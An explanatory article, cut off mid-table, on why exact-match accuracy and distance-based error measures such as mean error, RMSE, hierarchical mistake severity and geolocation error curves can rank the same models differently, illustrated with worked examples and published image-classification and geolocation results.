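# When exact-match accuracy and distance-based error disagree: why a model can be less often right yet have closer mistakes

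## What each measure counts, with a ten-item example

To compare predictive models, evaluators run them on the same test items and check their answers against reference answers established beforehand. They then use an evaluation measure to give each model a score and rank the models. An exact-match measure counts how often a model's answer equals the reference, while a distance-based measure records how far the answer is from it. The same answers can therefore put model A ahead under an exact-match measure and model B ahead under a distance-based one. This reversal can happen with correct arithmetic and ordinary data, even on a test of only ten items.

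### Answers that can be close

Distance is only useful as a measure when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Numbers are the clearest example. If a day reached 20 degrees, a forecast of 19 is off by 1 and a forecast of 5 is off by 15. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so measuring distance adds nothing to a count of errors.

Ordered grades include star ratings, survey answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and symptoms that a doctor calls mild, moderate or severe. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) place them between ordinary classes, which have no order, and continuous numbers, which don't come in separate steps. The usual distance is the number of steps between two grades, which assumes that all steps are equally large. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) work with baseball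 fans' ratings of a day at the ballpark, from 0 to 10, and point out that answering 6 when the fan gave a 7 is a different kind of mistake from answering 3.

Classes can also be close to each other if they are arranged in a tree. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, give the example that a house cat is nearer to a jaguar than to a dog in the biological taxonomy. A small tree might have "animal" at the top, "feline" and "canine" below it, house cat and jaguar under "feline", and dog under "canine". One way to measure distance is to count the edges on the path between two classes, as *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. House cat to jaguar is then 2 edges, and house cat to dog is 4. Another way is to take the height of the lowest node above both classes, meaning the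 length of the longest path from that node down to a leaf. In the small tree, this distance is 1 for house cat and jaguar and 2 for house cat and dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) defines its hierarchical error this way, on the grounds that confusing two breeds of dog does less harm than confusing a dog with a container ship.

For places, the natural measure of error is physical distance. *ARETE* (2025), a software package that uses language models to extract species records from text, scores coordinates with both ordinary accuracy and a version weighted by geographical distance, which penalizes large errors more than small ones. It compares place names as strings, using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be changed, added or deleted to turn one string into the other. For example, "Cintra" is 1 edit away from "Sintra", and "Lisboa"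 is 4 edits away from it.

Language models produce sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A sequence can differ from the reference in one token or in all of them, and overlap scores distinguish these cases. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Without GPUs* (2025), a paper on adapting language models, reports both exact match on the whole output string and Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

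Molecules have no obvious ruler. Chemists usually list the structural fragments that each molecule contains and ask how far the two lists overlap.

Atomic arrangements are the most demanding kind of answer in the group. In crystal structure prediction, a model receives a chemical formula and must predict the crystal's repeating cell and the position of every atom in it. Rotating a crystal, shifting it, or swapping two atoms of the same element leaves it the same crystal (Rincón, González and colleagues, 2026, *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction*). Measuring the distance between two crystals therefore requires first lining them up and deciding which atom corresponds to which. Exact equality is also impractical, since no model predicts a position to the last decimal place. The usual substitute is the match rate, the share of predictions that agree with a reference within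 preset tolerances.

### The measures and their formulas

In the formulas, $n$ is the number of test items, $y_i$ is the reference answer to item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, and $d(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$ is the distance between them. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas for accuracy, top-k accuracy, mean absolute error and RMSE follow *Metrics and scoring* in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning.

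**Exact-match accuracy**, or top-1 accuracy, is the share of items on which the model's single answer equals the reference:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

Exact-match accuracy ignores how far the wrong answers are from the truth. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on wireless networking problems, points out that an exact-match score treats a harmless rounding error the same as an answer in the wrong unit or of the wrong magnitude.

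Accuracy also gives no partial credit for answers with several parts. If an item calls for a set of labels, scikit-learn's version counts the item as right only when the whole set is right. The library also offers a milder alternative, the Hamming loss, which is the share of individual labels that are wrong. Suppose the reference answers to two items are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a model answers (0, 0) both times. Its accuracy is zero, and its Hamming loss is 0.75 because three of the four labels are wrong.

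**Top-k accuracy** is the share of items on which the reference is among the model's $k$ best-ranked guesses. With $\hat{y}_{i,j}$ for the guess that the model ranks in place $j$:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_{i,j} = y_i)$$

With $k = 1$, top-k accuracy is plain accuracy. If a model's first guess is right on two of four items and its second guess is right on one of the other two, its top-1 accuracy is 50% and its top-2 accuracy is 75%. The ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per picture because photographs often contain objects that the annotators did not label, and a model should not lose points for naming one of them. Top-k accuracy ignores where the right answer is in the list and how far off the other guesses are. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, object to ignoring how far off the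 guesses are. They give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree is a smaller problem than mistaking a person for a tree, yet both count as one error.

Śliwa (2025), in *Application of predictive machine learning in pen&paper RPG game design*, a thesis on predicting the difficulty level of monsters in a role-playing game, uses "accuracy@k" for the share of single answers that land within $k$ levels of the truth. The name can be confused with top-k accuracy, which allows several guesses per item and doesn't measure distance.

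**Mean error** is the average distance from the reference over all items, with right answers counted as zero. For numbers it goes by the name of mean absolute error, or MAE:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

Mean error ignores how the total error is divided among the items. Over ten items, a single miss of 8 and eight misses of 1 both give a mean error of 0.8. It also ignores whether each guess is too high or too low, so a model that always guesses too low can have the same mean error as one that errs in both directions. Hong and colleagues consider this a loss because the direction of a miss may be as informative as its size.

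**RMSE**, the root mean squared error, squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which brings the result back to the original unit:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives large misses more weight. The single miss of 8 has an RMSE of $\sqrt{64/10} \approx 2.53$, while the eight misses of 1 have an RMSE of $\sqrt{8/10} \approx 0.89$. RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error, and the two are equal only when every error is the same size. Like the mean absolute error, RMSE doesn't reflect the direction of errors or show how many items are exactly right. For example, ten misses of 1 have an RMSE of 1, and so does a single miss of about 3.16 among nine perfect answers.

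**Normalised RMSE** divides the RMSE by a scale $s$:

$$\text{normalised RMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{s}$$

Common choices for $s$ are the range, mean or spread of the true values. For crystals, *CrystalFlow* (2024), which presents a model for generating crystal structures, uses $(\bar{V}/N)^{1/3}$, where $\bar{V}$ is the cell volume calculated from averaged cell dimensions and $N$ is the number of atoms in the cell. This is roughly the typical distance between neighbouring atoms. A cell of 216 cubic ångströms with 8 atoms has a scale of 3 ångströms, so an RMSE of 0.3 ångströms becomes 0.1. Normalised RMSE doesn't show the absolute size of the error, so a value of 0.1 may stand for a fraction of an ångström or for many kilometres. Dividing every model's RMSE by the same constant doesn't change the models' ranking, but a normaliser that varies from item to item can.

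**Similarity scores** run the other way, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for a complete match. Some are distances turned upside down. Lanus and colleagues convert the number of edges between two classes in a tree into a score by comparing it with the longest path in the tree, $d_{\max}$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{d_{\max} - d(\hat{y}_i, y_i)}{d_{\max}}$$

In the small animal tree the longest path has 4 edges, so a jaguar in place of a house cat scores 0.5 and a dog scores 0. Other scores compare sets. The Jaccard similarity of two sets $P$ and $Q$ is the number of members they share, divided by the number of members that appear in either:

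$$J(P, Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

For classes in a tree, each set can hold a class and everything above it. House cat and jaguar then share "feline" and "animal" out of four distinct members, which gives 0.5. House cat and dog share only "animal" out of five, which gives 0.2. Chemists apply the same formula to lists of molecular fragments and call it Tanimoto similarity. A similarity score ignores any feature its designer left out, so two different molecules with identical fragment lists score 1.

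### Ten items, two models

Suppose two models predict how many minutes remain until a bus leaves, and the true values on ten test items range from 0 to 20. Model A is exactly right on six items and off by 10 minutes on the other four. Model B is exactly right on two items and off by 1 minute on the other eight.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 6/10 = 60% | 2/10 = 20% | A |
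| Mean error | (4 × 10)/10 = 4 | (8 × 1)/10 = 0.8 | B |
| RMSE | √(4 × 100/10) ≈ 6.32 | √(8 × 1/10) ≈ 0.89 | B |
| Normalised RMSE (range of 20) | 0.316 | 0.045 | B |
| Average similarity, (20 − distance)/20 | 0.80 | 0.96 | B |

Top-k accuracy for $k$ above 1 is missing from the table because each model gave only one guess per item.

A is right three times as often as B, but B's mean error is a fifth of A's. Under RMSE the gap in error widens to a factor of seven, because the squared RMSE equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the error sizes, which measures how unevenly the error is spread over the items. For A the sum is 16 + 24 = 40, and for B it is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. More than half of A's squared RMSE comes from this unevenness, since A is exactly right on six items and far off on the other four. The similarity row adds no new evidence for B, since this particular similarity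 score is only the mean error on a reversed scale.

Both rankings are calculated correctly. Accuracy measures how often a prediction is exactly right. Mean error measures how far off predictions are on average, and RMSE measures nearly the same thing but gives large errors more weight. Which measure matters depends on how the predictions will be used, and scikit-learn's advice to anyone free to choose a measure is to start there. A passenger who allows two minutes to spare will catch every bus with model B. With model A, the same passenger will either miss the bus or wait ten minutes longer than planned on four trips out of ten. But if the same numbers were bus lines instead of minutes, model A would clearly be the better guide, because somebody who needs line 12 is on the wrong bus whether they board line 13 or line 2.

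### Causes of disagreement

The reversal between A and B has a single source, the difference between how often each model misses and how badly. Real comparisons bring in others as well:

- Error frequency and error size are separate quantities, and a model can improve on one while it gets worse on the other.
- Evaluators who accept near misses must say how near, and the order of the models can change with the threshold.
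- When a model is unsure, the guess most likely to be exactly right is often a different guess from the one with the smallest expected distance.
- A list of several guesses may hold the right answer, or only a close one.
- Someone has to choose the distance and its scale, and another choice can produce another order.
- A long answer can be right in nearly every part and still fail an exact match.
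- In some fields evaluators average the error over successful predictions only, so that each model's average covers a different set of items.

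## How often a model is wrong and how far off it is

Mean error depends on both how often a model is wrong and how far off its wrong answers are, and a short calculation separates the two.

### Mean error as a product

Suppose a model gets $m$ of $n$ items wrong, and the distances on those $m$ items add up to $D$. Right answers have a distance of zero, so the mean error is $D/n$. Multiplying and dividing by $m$ gives

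$$\frac{D}{n} = \frac{m}{n} \times \frac{D}{m}$$

The fraction $m/n$ is the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy. The fraction $D/m$ is the **mistake severity**, the average distance over wrong answers only (some crystal researchers do the opposite and average over successful predictions only). In words:

$$\text{mean error} = \text{error rate} \times \text{mistake severity}$$

In the bus example, model A has an error rate of 0.4 and a severity of 10 minutes, which gives a mean error of 4 minutes. Model B has an error rate of 0.8 and a severity of 1 minute, which gives a mean error of 0.8 minutes. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so a reader can often work out a figure that a paper omits.

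### The condition for a ranking reversal

Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the error rates of two models and $s_A$ and $s_B$ their severities, and let A be the more accurate model, so that $e_A < e_B$. Model B has the lower mean error when $e_B s_B < e_A s_A$, or

$$s_B < s_A \times \frac{e_A}{e_B}$$

For the bus models, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.4/0.8 = 5, so B has the lower mean error as long as its average miss is below 5 minutes. A reversal requires B's misses to be smaller on average than A's, but that may not be enough. If B missed by 6 minutes on average, its misses would still be smaller than A's, but its mean error would be 4.8 minutes to A's 4, and A would be better on both measures.

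The ratio of two models' error rates determines how much lower the less accurate model's severity must be for it to have the lower mean error. A model with 98% accuracy makes twice as many mistakes as one with 99%, so its severity must be less than half as large. The gap between 49% and 50% accuracy is also one percentage point, but there a severity about 2% lower is enough.

RMSE splits in a similar way. If $r$ is the root mean squared distance over wrong answers only, then $\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{e} \times r$, and B has the lower RMSE when

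$$r_B < r_A \times \sqrt{\frac{e_A}{e_B}}$$

The square root makes the condition on B looser. For the bus models, the limit is 10 × √0.5 ≈ 7.07 minutes. If all eight of B's misses were 6 minutes, B would have a higher mean error than A (4.8 against 4) but a lower RMSE (5.37 against 6.32). Uneven misses make it harder for B to have the lower RMSE, because they raise $r$ above the severity. If B missed by 1 minute seven times and by 20 minutes once, its mean error would be only 2.7, but its RMSE would be 6.38, slightly worse than A's.

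### "Better mistakes" in image classification

Image classification has the longest record of measuring error rate and severity together. Severity is usually measured by the height of the lowest common ancestor, the lowest node above both the true and predicted classes in the class hierarchy.

For years this distance seemed to add nothing. The organisers of the ImageNet contest found that top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error all ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5 error. Bertinetto and colleagues later plotted the mistakes of well-known networks and found that the error rate had fallen steeply over the years while the distribution of severities had hardly changed. If severity is nearly the same for every model, then by the product formula mean error is close to a fixed multiple of the error rate, which may explain why the two measures ranked models the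 same way.

Bertinetto and colleagues tested whether training could reduce the severity of mistakes. Their first dataset, tieredImageNet-H, has 608 classes in a tree of height 13 taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. Their second, iNaturalist'19, has 1,010 classes of organisms in a biological taxonomy. The baseline was a network trained with cross-entropy, the standard training penalty, which depends only on the probability the network gives to the right class.

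They proposed two changes to this penalty. Hierarchical cross-entropy, or HXE, breaks the probability of a class into a chain of choices down the tree, such as "animal", then "feline", then "house cat", and a setting called α controls how much more weight the choices near the top get. Soft labels change the training target by moving some of the probability from the right class to other classes, with more going to close relatives. A setting called β controls the spread, and a low β spreads the probability widely. The comparison also included an older method by Barz and Denzler, which places classes on a sphere so that related ones lie close together.

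The results on tieredImageNet-H show the trade-off:

| Training method | Error rate | Severity | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| Barz and Denzler | 41.53% | 6.69 | 2.78 |

All four alternatives make milder mistakes than cross-entropy, but they make more of them. Cross-entropy is best on accuracy and mean error and does worse only on severity, although Bertinetto and colleagues described an inherent tension between accuracy and performance on the hierarchical measures. HXE with α = 0.5 lowered severity from 6.97 to 6.58, but it needed a severity below 6.97 × 31.58/37.24 ≈ 5.91 to beat cross-entropy on mean error.

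### How extra mistakes can lower the severity score

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, objected that a model can lower its severity without improving any answer. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes on 100 items, each at distance 6. Its severity is 6 and its mean error is 0.6. A second model makes the same ten mistakes and also gets twenty more items wrong, each at distance 1. Its severity is (60 + 20)/30 ≈ 2.67, and its mean error is 80/100 = 0.8. The second model is no better on any item and worse on twenty, and its accuracy is 70% rather than 90%, yet its severity is less than half the first model's.

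This happens because severity is an average over a set that the model itself determines. If a model already has $m$ mistakes with total distance $D$, and $m'$ new ones bring a further distance $D'$, then

$$\frac{D + D'}{m + m'} < \frac{D}{m} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{D'}{m'} < \frac{D}{m}$$

So any batch of new mistakes lowers the severity if it is milder than the existing average.

The figures for HXE fit this pattern. Per 100 images, cross-entropy makes 31.58 mistakes with a total distance of about 220, and HXE with α = 0.5 makes 37.24 mistakes with a total of about 245. Adding 5.66 mistakes with an average height of 4.4 to the cross-entropy results would give the HXE totals. We can't tell from these averages whether this happened, because HXE might also have made some severe mistakes milder while adding more new ones. Karthik and colleagues retrained the models and counted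 the mistakes at each height of the tree. With strong settings (β = 4 for soft labels and α = 0.6 for HXE), the number of mild mistakes grew while the number of severe ones stayed about the same. When they averaged over all images instead of only the mistakes, the models with the best severity had the worst mean error, and cross-entropy was close to the best.

The objection therefore casts doubt on reductions in severity that come with lower accuracy and no fall in mean error, as in every row below cross-entropy in the table. It does not apply where the error rate stays the same. For example, Bertinetto and colleagues found that on iNaturalist'19, a weak form of soft labels (β = 30) left the error rate at 44.0% and lowered severity from 2.43 to 2.35, which reduced mean error from 1.07 to 1.03.

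Soft labels lost even this advantage in mean error when Karthik and colleagues repeated the comparison without first shrinking the images, which made all the models more accurate. Cross-entropy now had an error rate of 40.4% and a mean error of 0.96, against 41.8% and 0.98 for soft labels. Dividing mean error by error rate gives a severity of about 2.38 for cross-entropy and 2.33 for soft labels, so soft labels still made slightly milder mistakes.

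Mean error can fall simply because a model makes fewer mistakes, so a low mean error is no evidence that the remaining mistakes are mild, as Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) point out in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*. They propose a stricter test, which a method passes only if it lowers severity without raising top-1 error. By the product formula, any method that passes also lowers mean error. The test is a good way to show that a method has learned something about the tree, but it is too strict for choosing a model when only distance matters, because bus model B would fail it when compared with model A.

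### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods do pass this test. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) gives the simplest example. It compares two models that identify diatoms, a group of microscopic algae. One model learned only species, while the other also learned the genus, family, order and class. Both identified 152 test images correctly and got 67 wrong, so any difference in mean error must come from severity. The hierarchical model named a species from the right genus in 62 of its 67 mistakes, against 45 for the species-only model. Its severity was 1.21 against 1.96, and its mean error was 0.37 against 0.60. The test set is small, but extra mild mistakes can't explain the lower severity because both models made the same number of mistakes.

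*H²EDL* (2026) describes a similar gain on photographs of aircraft. The new method's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a cross-entropy model, but 46.2% of its wrong answers had the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% of the cross-entropy model's.

A broader set of results comes from Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*. Their method gives every node of the class tree its own direction in the network's internal representation. A class uses its own direction and those of its ancestors, so related classes overlap. They tested it with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and with vision transformers (ViT), a newer design:

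| Dataset and network | Training method | Accuracy | Severity | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist-19, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 70.86% | 2.23 | 0.65 |
| | Hier-COS | 71.15% | 2.06 | 0.59 |
| iNaturalist-19, ViT | Cross-entropy | 78.39% | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| | Hier-COS | 80.81% | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| tieredImageNet-H, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 73.63% | 6.95 | 1.83 |
| | Hier-COS | 72.22% | 6.70 | 1.86 |
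| tieredImageNet-H, ViT | Cross-entropy | 75.10% | 6.77 | 1.69 |
| | Hier-COS | 74.71% | 6.60 | 1.67 |

On iNaturalist-19 with ResNet-50, Hier-COS makes fewer and milder mistakes, and nearly all of the fall in mean error comes from the milder mistakes. With the transformer, mean error falls only because there are fewer mistakes, which is the situation Garg and colleagues warned about. Part of that gain may not come from the tree, since Hier-COS trained several added layers on top of the fixed transformer, while the baseline trained only the output layer.

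On tieredImageNet-H, Hier-COS is less accurate than cross-entropy with both networks, so it has the lower mean error only if it meets the reversal condition. With ResNet-50, its severity would have to be below 6.95 × 26.37/27.78 ≈ 6.60, but it is 6.70, so cross-entropy has the lower mean error. With the transformer, the limit is 6.77 × 24.90/25.29 ≈ 6.67, and Hier-COS's severity is 6.60. Here the ranking does reverse, because cross-entropy is right more often but Hier-COS has the lower mean error. The differences are small, at 0.39 percentage points of accuracy and 0.02 levels of the tree in mean error, but the 95% confidence intervals over five training runs don't overlap on either measure.

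Information about the tree can also help without retraining. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) does this with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. A language model wrote the descriptions from prompts that mentioned a class's ancestors and compared it with its neighbours in the tree. On SUN-324, a set of scene photographs, accuracy rose from 70.08% to 74.78%, severity fell from 1.66 to 1.55, and mean error fell from 0.50 to 0.39. The error rate dropped by about 16% and severity by about 7%, so most of the fall in mean error came from making fewer mistakes.

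Liang and Davis's work also contains a new example of the flaw in the severity score. When they kept only the prompts that compare a class with its closest neighbours, severity improved on two of their five datasets, but accuracy and mean error got much worse. They attribute the lower severity to many additional mild mistakes.

Other accuracy gains come without a clear measure of how severe the remaining mistakes are. Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, built the class tree into the training penalty and raised top-1 accuracy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, by 4.66 percentage points on average over all 18. This is good evidence that using the tree need not reduce accuracy. To see whether mistakes followed the tree, they checked how often a ResNet-50 named the right family of aircraft, and found that their method did at least as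 well as cross-entropy in 59 of 70 families. But the same model's accuracy on exact aircraft variants had risen from 69.88% to 80.62%, and a model that names more variants correctly will normally get more families right as well. Reporting a severity score alongside accuracy would have separated this effect from any change in how severe the mistakes were.

Choosing among existing models by severity alone is even riskier, because their error rates may be far apart. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that answer questions about images of organisms, and they reported exact match alongside every score that gives partial credit for near misses.

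Chance can also make accuracy and distance rank models differently. *InformedXRD* (2026) tested five models on identifying a crystal's symmetry from its X-ray diffraction pattern and measured distance on a graph of related symmetry classes. The model with the best top-1 accuracy did not have the lowest mean distance. On the 325 test patterns, its accuracy was significantly higher than that of the model with the lowest mean distance (13.54% against 10.46%, p = 0.002). The difference in distance between the two was not significant, so it may be due to chance.

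## Accuracy within a tolerance and the curve of errors

When the answer is a point in a continuous space, such as a place on a map, models almost never get it exactly right. Coordinates with four decimal places pick out a spot about 11 metres across, and a model that puts a photograph on the right street will usually miss that spot. Evaluators therefore choose a tolerance and count a prediction as correct if it is within that tolerance of the true answer, as in the match rate for crystals. Each tolerance gives its own accuracy, and which of two models is more accurate can depend on the tolerance chosen.

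### The error curve

The error curve shows the accuracy at every tolerance at once. If $d_i$ is the distance between the prediction and the reference on item $i$, the height of the curve at tolerance $t$ is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(d_i \le t)$$

Bi and Bennett (2003) proposed this curve in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves* for comparing models that predict numbers. The horizontal axis shows the tolerance, and the vertical axis shows the share of predictions within it. The curve never falls as the tolerance grows, and it reaches 1 at the model's largest error.

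Several familiar measures are features of this curve. Exact-match accuracy is $F(0)$, its height at the left edge. Accuracy within a tolerance $\tau$ is $F(\tau)$, its height at one point. The median error is the tolerance at which it reaches one half. The mean error is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height 1:

$$\text{mean error} = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - F(t)\big)\,dt$$

A prediction that is off by 3 km is outside every tolerance below 3 km and inside every larger one, so it adds a strip 3 km long and $1/n$ high to the area above the curve. The strips' total area is therefore the sum of the errors divided by $n$, which is the mean error. Bi and Bennett joined the points of their curves with straight lines instead of steps, which makes the area slightly too small. On one industrial dataset they got an area of 0.2209, while the mean error was 0.2215.

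The mean squared error is a similar integral, except that large tolerances count for more:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \int_0^\infty 2t\,\big(1 - F(t)\big)\,dt$$

An error of 3 contributes $\int_0^3 2t\,dt = 9$, which is its square. The same method works for any loss $L(d)$, a penalty that depends on the distance $d$, if it starts at zero and changes smoothly. The average loss is $\int_0^\infty L'(t)\,(1 - F(t))\,dt$, where $L'(t)$, the slope of the loss, is the weight on tolerance $t$. Mean error gives every tolerance the same weight, while accuracy within a tolerance depends on a single point of the curve.

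### When one model is at least as good at every tolerance

If model A's curve is never below model B's, A does at least as well as B under every loss that never decreases as distance grows, including mean error, RMSE and the error rate at any tolerance. Statisticians call this relation between the curves first-order stochastic dominance.

The proof only requires sorting each model's errors from smallest to largest. A's smallest error can't be larger than B's smallest, A's second smallest can't be larger than B's second smallest, and so on. If A's fourth smallest error were 6 and B's were 5, then at a tolerance of 5, B would have at least four items within the tolerance and A at most three, so A's curve would be below B's there. The penalty for each of A's sorted errors is therefore no larger than the penalty for B's corresponding error, so A's total penalty is no larger than B's. The result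 applies to the errors as a set, so A may still do worse than B on many individual items.

If the curves cross, A is higher at one tolerance and B at another. With a loss of 1 for every error beyond the tolerance and 0 for smaller errors, A does better at the first tolerance and B at the second. Bi and Bennett say the best model depends on the modeller's goals, since a modeller may prefer one that fits almost all the data loosely or one that fits tightly but fails catastrophically on a few points.

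If two losses of this kind rank a pair of models differently, the models' curves must cross. The curves must also cross if the mean and median errors rank the models differently, because a model whose curve is higher everywhere can't have the larger median. Readers can therefore detect a crossing from summary figures when a paper doesn't print the curves.

The curves for the bus models in the ten-item example cross. A's curve starts at 0.6, stays flat up to 10 minutes and then jumps to 1. B's starts at 0.2 and jumps to 1 at 1 minute. A is therefore 0.4 higher at tolerances below 1 minute, B is 0.4 higher from 1 minute up to 10, and the two are equal from 10 minutes on. The area between the curves is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 where A is higher and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 where B is higher. The difference between these areas, 3.2 minutes, equals the difference between the models' mean errors, which are 4 minutes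 for A and 0.8 for B.

### How benchmarks score a guessed location

Image geolocation, the task of working out where a photograph was taken, has become a common test for vision-language models. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on a benchmark called IMAGEO-Bench. Its two main datasets contain 6,152 street scenes from 123 countries and 2,929 pictures of American restaurants, parks and other points of interest. Each model had to return an address and coordinates. Li and colleagues used the address to calculate how often the model got the city, state or country right, and the coordinates to calculate its mean and median error in kilometres along the Earth's surface.

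Other benchmarks report a few points on the error curve, usually at 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which researchers call the street, city, region, country and continent levels. Earlier work on locating Twitter users commonly used a tolerance of 161 km (100 miles). *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* (2019) compares accuracy within 161 km with mean and median error, which use a model's raw estimates but can vary widely and don't show performance at different geographic levels.

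The nicknames are misleading, because a guess can be within 25 km of the true location but in the wrong city. Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpoint*, report both figures for their model on OSV-5M, a large set of street-level photographs. It placed 35.6% of the images within 25 km but only 26.0% in the right city. Researchers seem to have confused the two measures. For an earlier model called LocDiff, Chuzhoy and colleagues list 11.0%, 46.3% and 77.0% as its accuracy within 25, 200 and 750 km. Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *X Marks the Spot*, list the same three numbers as its city, region and country accuracy, so at least one of the two tables must be mislabeled.

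Many papers on OSV-5M also report GeoScore, which is modelled on the online game GeoGuessr. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score falls exponentially with distance. The number of points lost therefore rises steeply over the first few hundred kilometres and hardly at all after several thousand.

### How borders affect the score

A model that places a photograph of Kehl, Germany, in Strasbourg, France, gets the country wrong but is off by only about 5 km, because the two are on opposite sides of the Rhine. If it places a photograph of Munich in Berlin, it gets the country right with an error of about 500 km.

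In IMAGEO-Bench, some guesses in the wrong country are closer than others in the right one. OpenAI's o3 was shown a wooded path in Echternach, a town on Luxembourg's border with Germany, and guessed Cochem, Germany. Its coordinates were about 69 km off, but the country was wrong. For a suburban road in Hildesheim, Germany, the same model guessed Potsdam, which is in the right country but about 213 km away. City borders have the same effect at a smaller scale. For a street in Cainta, just outside Metro Manila, o3 answered Quezon City, which is less than 12 km away but counts as the wrong city.

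The distance at which a guess becomes wrong depends on where the photograph was taken and on the direction of the error, so city and country accuracy are not points on the error curve. The dominance result holds only for losses determined by distance, so a model whose error curve is higher everywhere can still name the right country less often.

A score based on place names, like any exact match, treats all wrong answers alike. In an example from *GeoContext* (2026), the correct place is in New York, and the wrong answers "Lower Manhattan" and "Chicago" are about 1 km and 1,200 km away. Converting names into coordinates distinguishes these two answers but can create false successes. At a site in Paris, the conversion placed any answer no more specific than "Paris" at the city's central point, 0.761 km from the site. These answers therefore counted as correct within 1 km, which raised the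 success rate at that site by 20.7 percentage points.

A milder option is to give partial credit for place names. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts how many levels in a row a guess gets right, starting with the country and continuing through the province and city to the street. This distinguishes a wrong street from a wrong province, but a guess just across a national border still earns no credit.

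### Model pairs whose error curves cross

The clearest evidence of crossing comes from tables that give accuracy at several distances. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with Qwen-3-VL-30B on Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 Flickr photographs, and on EarthWhere, the benchmark by Qian and colleagues:

| Tolerance | Im2GPS3k, GPT-5.2 | Im2GPS3k, Qwen | EarthWhere, GPT-5.2 | EarthWhere, Qwen |
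|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 32.6% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| 25 km | 37.8% | 36.4% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 200 km | 48.8% | 50.8% | 26.5% | 27.8% |
| 750 km | 62.2% | 67.0% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| 2,000 km | 76.7% | 80.6% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

On both datasets, GPT-5.2 is ahead at 10 and 25 km, and Qwen is ahead at 200 km and beyond. GPT-5.2's short-range lead is at most two percentage points and could be due to chance on either dataset alone, but that is less likely because the lead appears on both.

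Chuzhoy and colleagues list the accuracy of 12 methods on Im2GPS3k at the five usual distances. Of the 66 pairs of methods, 20 cross, meaning that each method is strictly ahead of the other at one or more distances. For example, Img2Loc beats PIGEOTTO by 15.3% to 11.3% within 1 km but trails it by 82.8% to 85.3% within 2,500 km. In the other 46 pairs, one method is at least as good as the other at all five distances. Chuzhoy and colleagues' own model, Pinpoint, is ahead of the other 11 at every distance.

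Leading at five distances doesn't prove that a model leads at every distance, because the curves can also cross between those points. Pinpoint's accuracy rises from 20.5% at 1 km to 47.4% at 25 km, and that of the runner-up, GeoRanker, rises from 18.8% to 45.0%, so either could be ahead at 10 km.

On small test sets, two models' curves may cross by chance. In the part of EarthWhere drawn from YouTube videos, Qian and colleagues found that o3 placed a larger share of photographs within 1 km than GPT-4o did (55.2% against 47.4%) but a smaller share within 200 km (74.0% against 81.1%), with web search allowed for both. But each model answered only about 95 of these questions, and GPT-4o placed only six more photographs within 200 km than o3 did.

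### When summary measures give opposite rankings

City accuracy, country accuracy, GeoScore and mean error can rank the same models in several different orders. Wei and colleagues compiled results on the 210,000 test images of OSV-5M, including these four:

| Model | City accuracy | Country accuracy | GeoScore | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
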